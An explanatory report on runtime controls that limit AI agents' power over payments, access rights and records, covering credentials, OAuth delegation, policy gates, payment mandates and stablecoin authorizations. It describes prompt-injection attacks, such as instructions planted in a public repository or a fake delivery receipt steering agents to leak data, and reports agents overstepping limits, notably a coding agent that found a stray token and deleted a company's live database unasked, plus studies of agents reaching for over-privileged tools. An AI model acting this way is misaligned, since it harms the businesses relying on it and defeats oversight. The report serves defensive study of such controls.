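# Limiting what AI agents can do to money, access and legal records: runtime controls and where they fail

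## How an AI agent's decision becomes a payment, an access right or a record

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other programs, known as tools. An agent can pay an overdue bill, for example, whereas a chatbot can only draft a letter about it. Companies now connect agents to payment systems, to the settings that control who may log in, and to systems of record, which are databases that an organisation or the law treats as the authoritative version. A bad choice by the model can then cost somebody money, give the wrong person access to an account, or leave a false entry that an insurer or a court later accepts as true.

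Training and testing before an AI agent starts work make bad choices rarer. Runtime controls limit what the agent can do while it is working, hold an action until someone has reviewed it, or help repair the damage afterwards. Most are old practices from accounting, computer security and database engineering that companies are now applying to AI agents.

### One payment, from request to effect

A hypothetical manufacturer's accounts-payable department, which pays its suppliers, uses an AI agent to read invoices and match them to orders. The agent also has three tools that let it pay a supplier, give a colleague access to the supplier system (which holds contracts, invoices and bank details), and correct a supplier's registered details, such as its legal name, tax number or bank account. Some products on sale are fairly close to this. Tipalti, a payments-software company, markets an agent that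 links invoice capture, approvals, payment and reconciliation, and lets customers choose which activities need a person. The research firm Forrester wrote in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that many organisations already leave invoice capture entirely to software, but warned that real autonomy is much rarer than the marketing suggests.

Suppose a manager types "Pay Northgate Bearings what we owe for October." The request doesn't specify which invoices to pay or whether to deduct a credit note for a returned crate. The model decides these things in its plan, after reading the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note. It then makes a tool call, a structured request that another program executes. The call must contain exact values: supplier 4471, invoice 2093, €18,400.00, the account ending 0932, today's date. If the model misread the invoice, the call now contains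 that mistake as an exact number.

Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced in late 2024. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes the sequence. The program that hosts the model connects to a server and copies the names and plain-language descriptions of the server's tools into the text that the model reads. The model picks a tool, and the server executes the call and returns the result as more text for the model to read. Because the model does not connect to the bank directly, a control can be placed between them.

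The payment system next checks a credential, the key or token that it accepts as proof that a caller may act. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it allows. The check determines whether this caller may pay suppliers, but a valid credential is not evidence that Northgate delivered the bearings. The check may not even establish who is calling. Nudge Security, a company that tracks software use inside organisations, found that agents often run on the credentials of the employee who built them (Help Net Security, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, 2026). The logs then show the employee's name, which makes it hard to tell which actions were the agent's. Delegation means passing some of one party's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another, and its crudest form is sharing a whole login.

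If the credential is valid, the system executes the call by writing the payment into the ledger and sending an instruction to the bank. Outside the company, Northgate's bank then credits the account, Northgate's credit department lifts a hold on the next order, and a driver sets off with it. At some point the payment reaches finality, meaning the company that made it can no longer withdraw it.

### Where the controls sit

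Each kind of control acts at its own place on this path.

| Control | Where it acts | What it could do to the Northgate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | At the credential check | The agent's token allows payments to suppliers already on file and nothing else |
| Mandate: a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, from whom and within what limits | Signed beforehand; a program compares the payment with it | The finance director has signed for listed suppliers, up to €20,000 an invoice |
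| Policy gate: a program outside the model that allows, holds or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules | Between the tool call and execution | The gate holds any payment to a bank account that has been on file for less than 30 days |
| Human approval | Before execution, usually for actions that a gate has held | An accountant compares the invoice with the delivery note |
| Staged release: giving an agent real authority in steps, or holding an action in a pending state before it takes effect | Across weeks of deployment, or just before the effect | The payment waits until five o'clock, and anyone in finance can cancel it |
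| Reversal or compensating action: restoring the earlier state, or offsetting the action with a new one such as a refund | After the effect | The company asks Northgate to send the money back |

An approval is a recorded decision that an action may happen, while an allowance is the system's current permission to execute it. If the accountant approves the payment at noon and Northgate's bank details change at three, the approval stays on file, but a careful system would withdraw the allowance.

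Companies check agents' payments at different points. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, ran an agent that assembled 14 batches of supplier payments in its first five weeks of production, totaling 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. A human or a separate system still had to approve the release of the money, according to PYMNTS' *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. In a live pilot by Visa and two invoicing companies, BILL and Billtrust, a person gives approval earlier. The customer approves the invoice, and an agent then initiates and completes the payment on the supplier's website, using a substitute card credential and controls tied to the approved instruction, according to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*. Basware, an invoicing company, passes every agent action through a central policy engine before execution, according to The Paypers'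 *Basware launches AI agents for autonomous invoice processing*.

The ideas behind these arrangements are decades old. Separation of duties comes from accounting. The party who prepares a transaction may not also approve or release it, so fraud normally needs two people. In *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Ben Palacio, an IT analyst for a Californian county, applies this rule to AI, writing that no AI system should approve its own actions or validate its own outputs. Least privilege comes from computer security. Under this principle, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Database engineers developed the database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, so that a crash partway through doesn't leave an incomplete entry.

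Transactions and least privilege both have limits here. A transaction protects only what is inside the database, and Northgate's bank is outside it. Least privilege is often not followed in practice. *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, a SecurityBuzz article, reports that the software company Oso and Cyera Research examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that 96% went unused over 90 days. These permissions do little harm while employees ignore them, but an agent that uses an employee's login has all of them too and may try any that looks useful.

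### Money, access and records

When an agent makes a payment, changes an access right or files a record, the result looks much the same inside the database. A row changes, and an administrator with a backup could restore the old value. The three actions differ in their effects outside the database.

Once the agent pays Northgate, the recipient can spend the money. Getting it back depends on the recipient and the banks, and a correct ledger is little help if the account is already empty.

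When an agent grants access, it lets another party act, perhaps months later, and the harm depends on what that party does. For example, if the agent gives the wrong colleague access to the supplier system, the company can revoke it immediately. But the colleague keeps any contracts they have already copied, and any access they passed to others may remain.

Registered details matter because people who never deal with the agent rely on them. A tax office may send a notice to the address on file, and a lender may check the legal name before it extends credit. If the agent enters the wrong name and someone corrects it a week later, any decision the lender has already made using the wrong name stands until somebody tells the lender.

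Because of these differences, engineers sort actions by whether their effects can be undone or made good. An action is reversible if someone can restore the prior state exactly, compensable if someone can make it good at some cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. A tool call can change class within hours, as a pending payment does when the bank sends it.

The three powers are also more dangerous when one agent holds them all. Suppose the agent receives an email that appears to come from Northgate and gives a new bank account. It updates the registered details, and the next morning it pays the October invoice to the account on file. Both calls are within scope and have valid parameters, but the money goes to a thief. In a traditional finance department, one clerk maintains supplier details and another releases payments, so that this kind of theft requires two mistakes. PYMNTS, in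 *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026), warned that a company which gives one AI access to email, procurement, accounting software and payment channels can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The manufacturer could write a rule into the agent's prompt, the standing text the model reads before each task, that it must never change a supplier's bank account without telephoning the supplier. The model would probably follow the rule most of the time. But it reads the rule as text, alongside the invoices and emails, and the rule only makes it more likely to telephone first. If the model calls the tool without telephoning, nothing in the prompt stops the call.

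Outsiders can exploit this with prompt injection, text in material the agent reads that steers it away from its user's instructions. The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Of the developers, 47% reported seeing an agent do something unintended because it obeyed instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material it was reading, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, said that models in the company's own tests were nearly perfect at recognising phishing, but that recognising it did not make an agent stop in the middle of a task.

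Even without an attacker, an agent can perform a valid action in the wrong context, as Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the agent company Kovant, pointed out in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). For instance, an agent booking a trip for one traveller may have permission to query everyone's travel preferences. Sarrafi argued for controls that interrupt such actions without relying on the agent to regulate itself. His company sells agents and 1Password sells access controls, so both have a commercial interest, but the technical point does not depend on them.

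Removing a tool or a credential makes any call that depends on it fail, whatever the model chooses. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, explains that an agent's tools define its action space, the set of actions it can take. For example, ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool or provides another route, such as a browser tool with the login. If the manufacturer removes the payment tool but leaves the agent a web browser with a saved bank login, the agent can still make payments through the bank's website.

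Instructions and training are still worth having because they reduce the number of bad calls the gate has to catch. But a company that needs to know the most its agent could pay out in a day has to check what the credential and the gate allow.

### How many agents hold this authority

Nobody has a direct count of how often AI agents make payments, grant access or change records. The closest available evidence is Stein's collection of 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, sorted into tools that read data, tools that help with reasoning and tools that change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. The number of servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads don't measure use, since someone may have installed a tool only to try it, and the collection excludes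 private company tools. Software and IT work also accounted for about 90% of server downloads, compared with 5% for business management, finance and customer service.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

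That last figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all calls, most of which are routine steps. It still amounts to some 8,000 calls in the sample. An accounts-payable agent that reads forty documents and then makes one irrevocable payment would score under 3% on the same measure, although the payment is the purpose of its work. Software engineering supplied nearly half the calls and finance no more than a few percent. Claude classified each call from its context and could not tell a real trade from a simulated one. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is better read as an upper limit. The data come from one provider and cover late 2025 and early 2026.

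Survey estimates of how many companies let AI agents act alone vary widely, mostly because the surveys define autonomy differently. *Agents of Change*, a June 2026 survey by the tax-software company Avalara, covered more than 1,500 senior finance leaders whose firms had deployed, piloted or evaluated agents. For accounts payable and invoicing, 11% let AI act alone, with people reviewing only the exceptions, according to FM magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*. The article added that in every process, the most common arrangement was for AI to recommend an action that a human had to approve. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found a similar share in January among 418 IT and security professionals. In its survey, 13% ran fully autonomous agents, while 53% allowed autonomy for low-risk tasks and required human review for the rest, according to The Paypers' *CSA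 survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

Some published figures are much higher. CIO Dive cited a June report by the same alliance in which 62% of financial-services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, which presumably counts any degree of it. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies, more than half said that their AI could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. But the question also covered chatbots and older process automation, and the answers reflect what managers believe about their own teams, as Help Net Security pointed out in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). The better-supported estimate is that about one in ten firms already interested in agents lets money leave the company with no person involved.

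Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and half had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised or unintended action by an agent in the past year. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, more than half of those with a confirmed or suspected incident reported an unauthorised external call or transaction, and over four in ten reported that an agent had modified or deleted data. Those shares are roughly a quarter and a fifth of everyone surveyed, and they include suspected as well as confirmed cases. In the Avalara survey, 30% of finance leaders had not updated their internal controls in the past year to account for agents.

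## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

Every later control in the payment path handles only calls that the agent's credentials allow. A company can lend the agent an employee's login, give it a service account (a login that belongs to a program), or give it its own identity, with some rights delegated by a person.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Lending an agent an employee's login takes almost no setup, but it lets the agent do everything the employee can. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. A user connects an agent with an older type of access token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The job needs two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the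 user can reach. An attacker can exploit this extra access. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer type of token, limited to reading a single repository, would have prevented this.

Companies have run backups and other routine jobs on service accounts for decades. But as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a conventional service account runs a stable program on resources chosen in advance, whereas an agent picks its tools as it works, and what it reads influences the choice. When several agents share one account, the log shows the same name for all of them, and nobody can revoke one agent's access without revoking the others' too. Many such accounts use a static key, a fixed secret that works for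 whoever holds it.

If the agent has its own identity, the manufacturer can suspend it without locking out the accounts-payable manager, and the log can name both the agent and the manager. Surapani and colleagues propose that the company record who owns the agent, which tools it may use, whom it acts for and until when. Someone has to keep that record current, because an agent approved to read calendars poses a different risk once somebody adds a payment tool, even if its code has not changed.

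### Recording who acts, and for what

Most systems that support delegation use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person without receiving the person's password. The person logs in and consents, and an authorization server issues an access token limited to scopes such as "read invoices". The Model Context Protocol also uses OAuth.

An ordinary OAuth token need not show that an agent is involved. *RFC 8693*, the standard for token exchange, defines how to record both the user and the agent. Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay Northgate. The agent's software sends the authorization server one token that identifies the manager and another that identifies the agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token that names the manager as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the software sends only the manager's token, the result is impersonation, and the new token identifies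 only the manager to the payment system. The manager's token can also name the agent that may act for her, so the server can refuse any other. The new token can permit less than the manager's original token and can expire quickly; one in the standard's examples lasts a minute.

Recording two names does not limit the payment. A scope called "payments" covers both €18,400 to Northgate and €184,000 to a stranger. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, addresses this with rich authorization requests, which replace the one-word scope with a structured description of the action. Its example is a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant at a stated bank account. The authorization server shows these details to the user, and if the user consents, that server and the payment service enforce them together. A token of this kind for the October invoice could not be used to pay a thief's account.

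A hurried developer can easily request too much access in this format, because a request covers every combination of the values it lists. Listing "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. To let an agent read contacts and write photos, but not write contacts, the developer has to write two separate entries. Token exchange works the same way, so software that requests several scopes at several services is asking for every scope at every service.

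### Where a company can narrow an agent's privilege

A company can restrict an agent at any of five levels. The examples are for the manufacturer's agent.

| Level | What the company restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent has at all | The agent has no tool for changing a supplier's details |
| Invocation | Whether the agent may call a tool it has, at this moment | The payment tool works only while a matched invoice is open |
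| Argument | The values inside the call | The amount is at most €20,000 and the bank account is already on file |
| Data returned | What the tool sends back to the model | A search returns Northgate's contract and no other supplier's |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | The sub-agent that reads invoices cannot pay them |

Giving an agent fewer tools is the crudest of these measures and the easiest to understand, but companies often skip it. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically use all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. OpenAI leaves the choice to users, and its documentation advises them to enable only the connectors that the current task requires. Google's Gemini switches some tools off under certain conditions, but a determined attacker can get around that with several layers of injected instructions.

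Ordinary OAuth scopes control which operations an agent can invoke but mostly can't limit how it uses them. A scope that allows an agent to send email does not specify to whom, about what or how often. To restrict a call's arguments, a company needs either rich authorization requests or a policy gate that inspects each call.

The delegation level matters because a large task often passes through several agents. An orchestrator, the agent that receives the request, splits it up and assigns the parts to sub-agents, which may delegate further. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats every agent in the chain as a possible entry point for an attacker. Some credential designs let the orchestrator attach extra conditions to a token before passing it on, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient. The receiving system must then be able to interpret and check those conditions.

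### How well narrowing works

It is hard to know in advance which tools a task needs. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to find out by experiment, using 325 simulated tasks and 160 tools from three public test sets. Their system takes a tool away, reruns the task in a sandbox that resets each time, and records whether the agent still finishes. The tool's necessity is a simple difference:

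necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one case, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the file-reading tool, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference because the agent could read the same logs as files. But 31% of the unrestricted runs had used the command line, so an administrator who kept the most-used tools would have kept it, even though it can do a lot of damage.

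The system then sorts tasks into a handful of roles, each with its own short tool list. The average list shrank from 45.7 tools to 9.9. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, against 79.4% with full access, a difference that could be chance. The "blast radius" fell from 100% to 15.9%. This is the share of high-risk tools that an attacker can reach by starting from one compromised tool and moving to others through the data and credentials they exchange. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of 486 prompt-injection attacks, compared with 58.2% under full access.

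The 15.9% is a share of tools, not of possible losses. The manufacturer's agent would keep its payment tool, because its job is to make payments, and Luo and colleagues found that the attacks that still worked were concentrated in tasks that needed write access. The results were also worse on the test set with the most tools, where agents completed 71.3% of tasks and an attacker could reach 23.6% of the high-risk tools. The tests used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and simulated tools that gave less varied responses than real ones would. Still, the main finding is encouraging: most of the tools an agent holds by default contribute little to its work.

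Even an agent with a short tool list can hold permissions it doesn't need for most of a job. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this excess by counting the permissions an agent holds but does not need at each step, then adding up the counts. In a job with three steps (reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message), an agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a score of 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the score is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission instead expires after its step, the score is 0.

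Across 12 constructed workflows, full access scored 117.33 on average, compared with 26 for a list of permissions fitted to the task and 13 for permissions granted on demand. In all three cases, 13 points of that average came from permissions the agent had already finished using. Only making permissions expire removed those points; choosing the right permissions at the start did not reduce them.

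Yu and colleagues also ran a small live test in which Qwen2 7B, an old, small model, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved email went out, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another email to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in the nine where the agent still had permission to send and failed in the three where that permission had expired. The model finished its assigned task every time. The test used only one workflow, one model and one injected text, so it is a demonstration and can't show how often such attacks succeed. The expiring permissions also required the researchers to tell the system exactly what each step needed, which a company can rarely do.

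Revoking a permission does not erase what an agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose recording the kinds of authority an agent has held since its session began. They would forbid any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or make changes, even if the agent has since given one of these up. Within that limit, the agent can temporarily borrow extra authority by drawing on a budget. The amount deducted includes a multiplier, 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third outright. The researchers have not yet tested how well this works.

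#### Telling the agent what its tools can do

A model might also use less authority if it knew how much each tool carried. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could complete the task, three ordinary and three with greater authority. For instance, the agent could change an employee's manager by using the normal personnel form or by overwriting the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

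Without help, the models turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in between 1.5% of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 63.4% (Qwen3-30B, a small open model). Labeling each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10 cut this rate on most models, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead did not help, and they clearly raised the rate on two models.

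Much of the improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest drop, 15.1 of the 19.3 points became cases where the agent tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level worked better. The share of tasks this model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, but in almost half it still used one or did not finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but with no labels or instruction it completed only a fifth of the tasks. In most of the others, it stopped and reported the errors.

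Tool errors caused most of the overreaching. When no tool failed, the two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. A company that tests its agent only when every tool is working will miss much of this behavior.

Training can also reduce how often an agent uses more authority than a task requires. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for doing this. In tests on 500 other tasks, the share of runs in which the model used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The 0.79% figure comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the model from the best training run completed 97.6% of tasks safely, while those from the other two completed about 86%. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission gates and sandboxes,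 because the model can still request anything its credentials allow.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and sent a single volumeDelete request naming the storage volume that held the live database. Railway's interface confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume immediately. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used did not.

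The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers. Railway also issued tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and could limit a project token to one environment, such as the test copy. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

The deletion also spread to the backup records, so for a time the website showed the backups as unavailable. Railway recovered the database, with all the customer's data, from the separate disaster copies it keeps at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. It has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

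The founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a different account. In a post on X, he described about nine seconds of deletion and 30 hours of disruption, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the test environment. Crane wrote of "systemic failures" at both the AI tool and Railway, and said that Railway's interface had wiped the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Crane and Railway agree that the data came back, so at least one copy must have survived, though a customer looking at the website during the disruption could not have known that.

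They also differ over responsibility. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had skipped safeguards Railway had already built. But the token allowed the call, so the agent did not bypass any limit on the credential. According to a summary of Crane's post on bubbles.town, a weak source, the token was created to add and remove web domains. If so, a token for the production project might not have helped much, because Railway's project tokens limit where the holder can act but apparently not what it can do there. A token for only the test environment would have prevented the deletion.

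Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, offers a fixed set of tools, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent with access to the user's files could still find an old token in one of them, as the agent in this incident did, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

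Amazon faced a similar argument over a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the outage had affected a single cost-reporting service in one region, and that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

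In both incidents, an agent attempting a repair used a permission that nobody had meant it to use. The agent's role therefore matters, even though Amazon may well be right about the permissions.

### Why narrow credentials still fail

Both incidents involved scopes that were plainly too wide. Narrowing them is difficult even for a company that tries hard, partly because it cannot fully predict what its agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle delegation. Comments closed on April 2, 2026. The proposed project would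 apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents inside companies, and would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

The same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another, so even a complete list of an agent's actions would not show which ones to allow. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and code for particular jobs. One skill for tracking periods of focused work could draw a graph from records on the user's machine. When the user asked only for the graph, the skill also had the agent collect details of the machine and its command history, and send them with the report to an account on the messaging service Telegram. Of 68,312 working skills from public marketplaces, *SkillScope* confirmed that 6,590, or nearly one in ten, did more than some ordinary request required. Permanently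 banning agents from sending reports out would block legitimate work when a user does ask for a report to be sent.

Broad scopes are also easier to issue. An agent with a narrow token stops whenever it needs another permission, and a person has to decide whether to grant it. A broad token avoids these interruptions, and the harm appears only if something goes wrong. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for elastic privilege cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Those workflows run fixed scripts, whose required permissions are much easier to list than an agent's.

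When agents delegate to other agents, the original limits tend to get lost. For example, a manager asks for the October invoices, an orchestrator agent summarises this for a sub-agent as "pay Northgate", and the sub-agent calls the payment tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the manager or the month. Token exchange only partly fixes this. A token can list every agent in the chain, but the standard by Jones and colleagues requires the receiving system to ignore the earlier ones when it decides whether to allow a call. If the payment system trusts the last agent but not the one that instructed it, it is not allowed to refuse the call for that reason, even though the token names the untrusted agent.

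Cancelling authority can fail in the same way. Exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so if the manager's token is revoked, the agent's may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation. There is also no standard method for checking that one rich authorization request asks for less than another, as Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged. The answer depends on each service's rules, which makes it hard to guarantee that authority shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next. The record-keeping is also unfinished. McGuinness (2026) noted in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

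Finally, an agent can stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing. The manager asked the agent to pay what the company owed Northgate for October, and a credit note for a returned crate reduced that amount. If the agent overlooks the credit note and pays the full €18,400, it has still paid the right supplier, at the right account, for less than the maximum, with a token issued for that purpose. A narrower token would block this payment only if someone had already worked out the correct amount, which was the agent's job.

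## Payment mandates and spending limits

A payment mandate, like the one the manufacturer's finance director signed, can set limits that most credentials can't. Shoppers also need such limits when they let an agent buy for them, and most public designs and security research are about shopping.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is one of the most detailed designs. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its login standards, whose working groups will continue to standardise it.

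### Who signs and who checks

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. A shopping agent finds products and assembles the order, and a merchant supplies them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods, and a payment processor collects the money for the merchant. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen where the user reads and approves what the agent proposes. It must run on ordinary code, without an AI model. One company can fill several of these roles.

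Each purchase needs two mandates. The agent gives the merchant a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and gives the credential provider a payment mandate, which covers the money. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, while a closed mandate authorises one finished order at one price.

The merchant signs the finished order, and both closed mandates carry a hash of that signed order, which links them to each other. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing anything in the document changes the string. If a thief attaches the payment mandate to a different order, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

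When the user is present, the purchase runs like this:

1. The user asks for a pair of shoes, and the agent assembles an order with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the order.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has, and picks one.
4. The agent drafts the two closed mandates, each containing the order's hash, and the trusted surface shows them to the user.
5. The user approves, and the trusted surface obtains the signatures.
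6. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card and is limited to this purchase.
7. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed. Its processor checks that the token belongs to that order, then takes the money.
8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence along with the mandates.

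The signature in step 5 doesn't have to come from a key the user holds. According to *AP2 Mandates*, from the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the key may belong to the user's payment credential or to the platform that provides the agent. With a platform key, the merchant has to trust the platform's claim that the user approved.

When the user will be away, the trusted surface shows limits instead of a finished order. In one example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants, and the user then approves the open mandates and leaves. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so nobody else can use it, and AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows.

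Once the agent finds a suitable pair, the merchant signs the order as before, but the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider check that the user approved this agent's key and that the purchase is within the limits. A merchant who is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

Whoever builds the payment mandate chooses its limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines types of limits, including a list of permitted merchants, a list of permitted cards or accounts, a range for the amount and, for a mandate the agent may use repeatedly, a total budget.

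### Who enforces the limit when money moves

A mandate limits payments only if something rejects those that violate it, and for card payments the issuing bank can do this. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and Stripe, the merchant receives a card token restricted by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. The substitute card credential in Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust appears to work similarly.

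*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi et al., 2026) contrasts cards with stablecoins, digital currencies that usually track the dollar. A card's issuer checks the payment token's merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. A stablecoin payment has no bank to make those checks, only a token contract, the blockchain program that keeps the balances.

Many agents pay in stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. When an agent requests data from a web service, the service replies with a price and the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats its request with the authorization attached. A third party called a facilitator then submits the authorization to the blockchain. The token contract checks the signature, payer, recipient, amount and validity dates, and that the authorization is unused. It does not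 check which order the payment is for or who submitted it, because the agent's signature doesn't cover those details, so it cannot enforce a user's mandate that names a specific order.

You and colleagues call this difference the authority gap:

authority gap = payments that the signature makes possible − payments that the mandate allows

You et al. sorted the ways a payment can violate its mandate into nine classes. Money can go to the wrong recipient, move on the wrong blockchain, or move after the deadline or after the payer has revoked permission. A single transfer can be too large, the transfers can add up to too much, or the signature can remain valid for further payments. The wrong party can submit the payment, or a merchant can credit it to the wrong order. The researchers predicted which of these violations each of 12 ways of authorising a payment would prevent, then attempted the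 violations on local copies of the contract code in use. All 31,800 trials came out as predicted. Because the same code behaves the same way every time, they suggest counting these as 106 separate checks, each repeated with 300 random mandates.

The usual x402 payment prevented seven of the nine violations. It allowed the wrong party to submit the payment and a payment for one order to pass as payment for another at the same price. An unlimited allowance, an older method in which the payer lets somebody else draw on the account, prevented only three.

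You and colleagues also sampled 26,653 authorizations that people and agents had redeemed on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, between May and November 2026. Any holder of the signature could have redeemed 98.7% of them. The harm is limited because the holder cannot redirect the money or increase the amount. But the holder can delay the payment, or submit it before the facilitator does, so that the service registers a failed payment and refuses the data although the customer has paid. The median authorization had about five minutes left when it was redeemed, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. The median payment was about half a cent. The researchers measured how exposed the payments were and did not observe any abuse.

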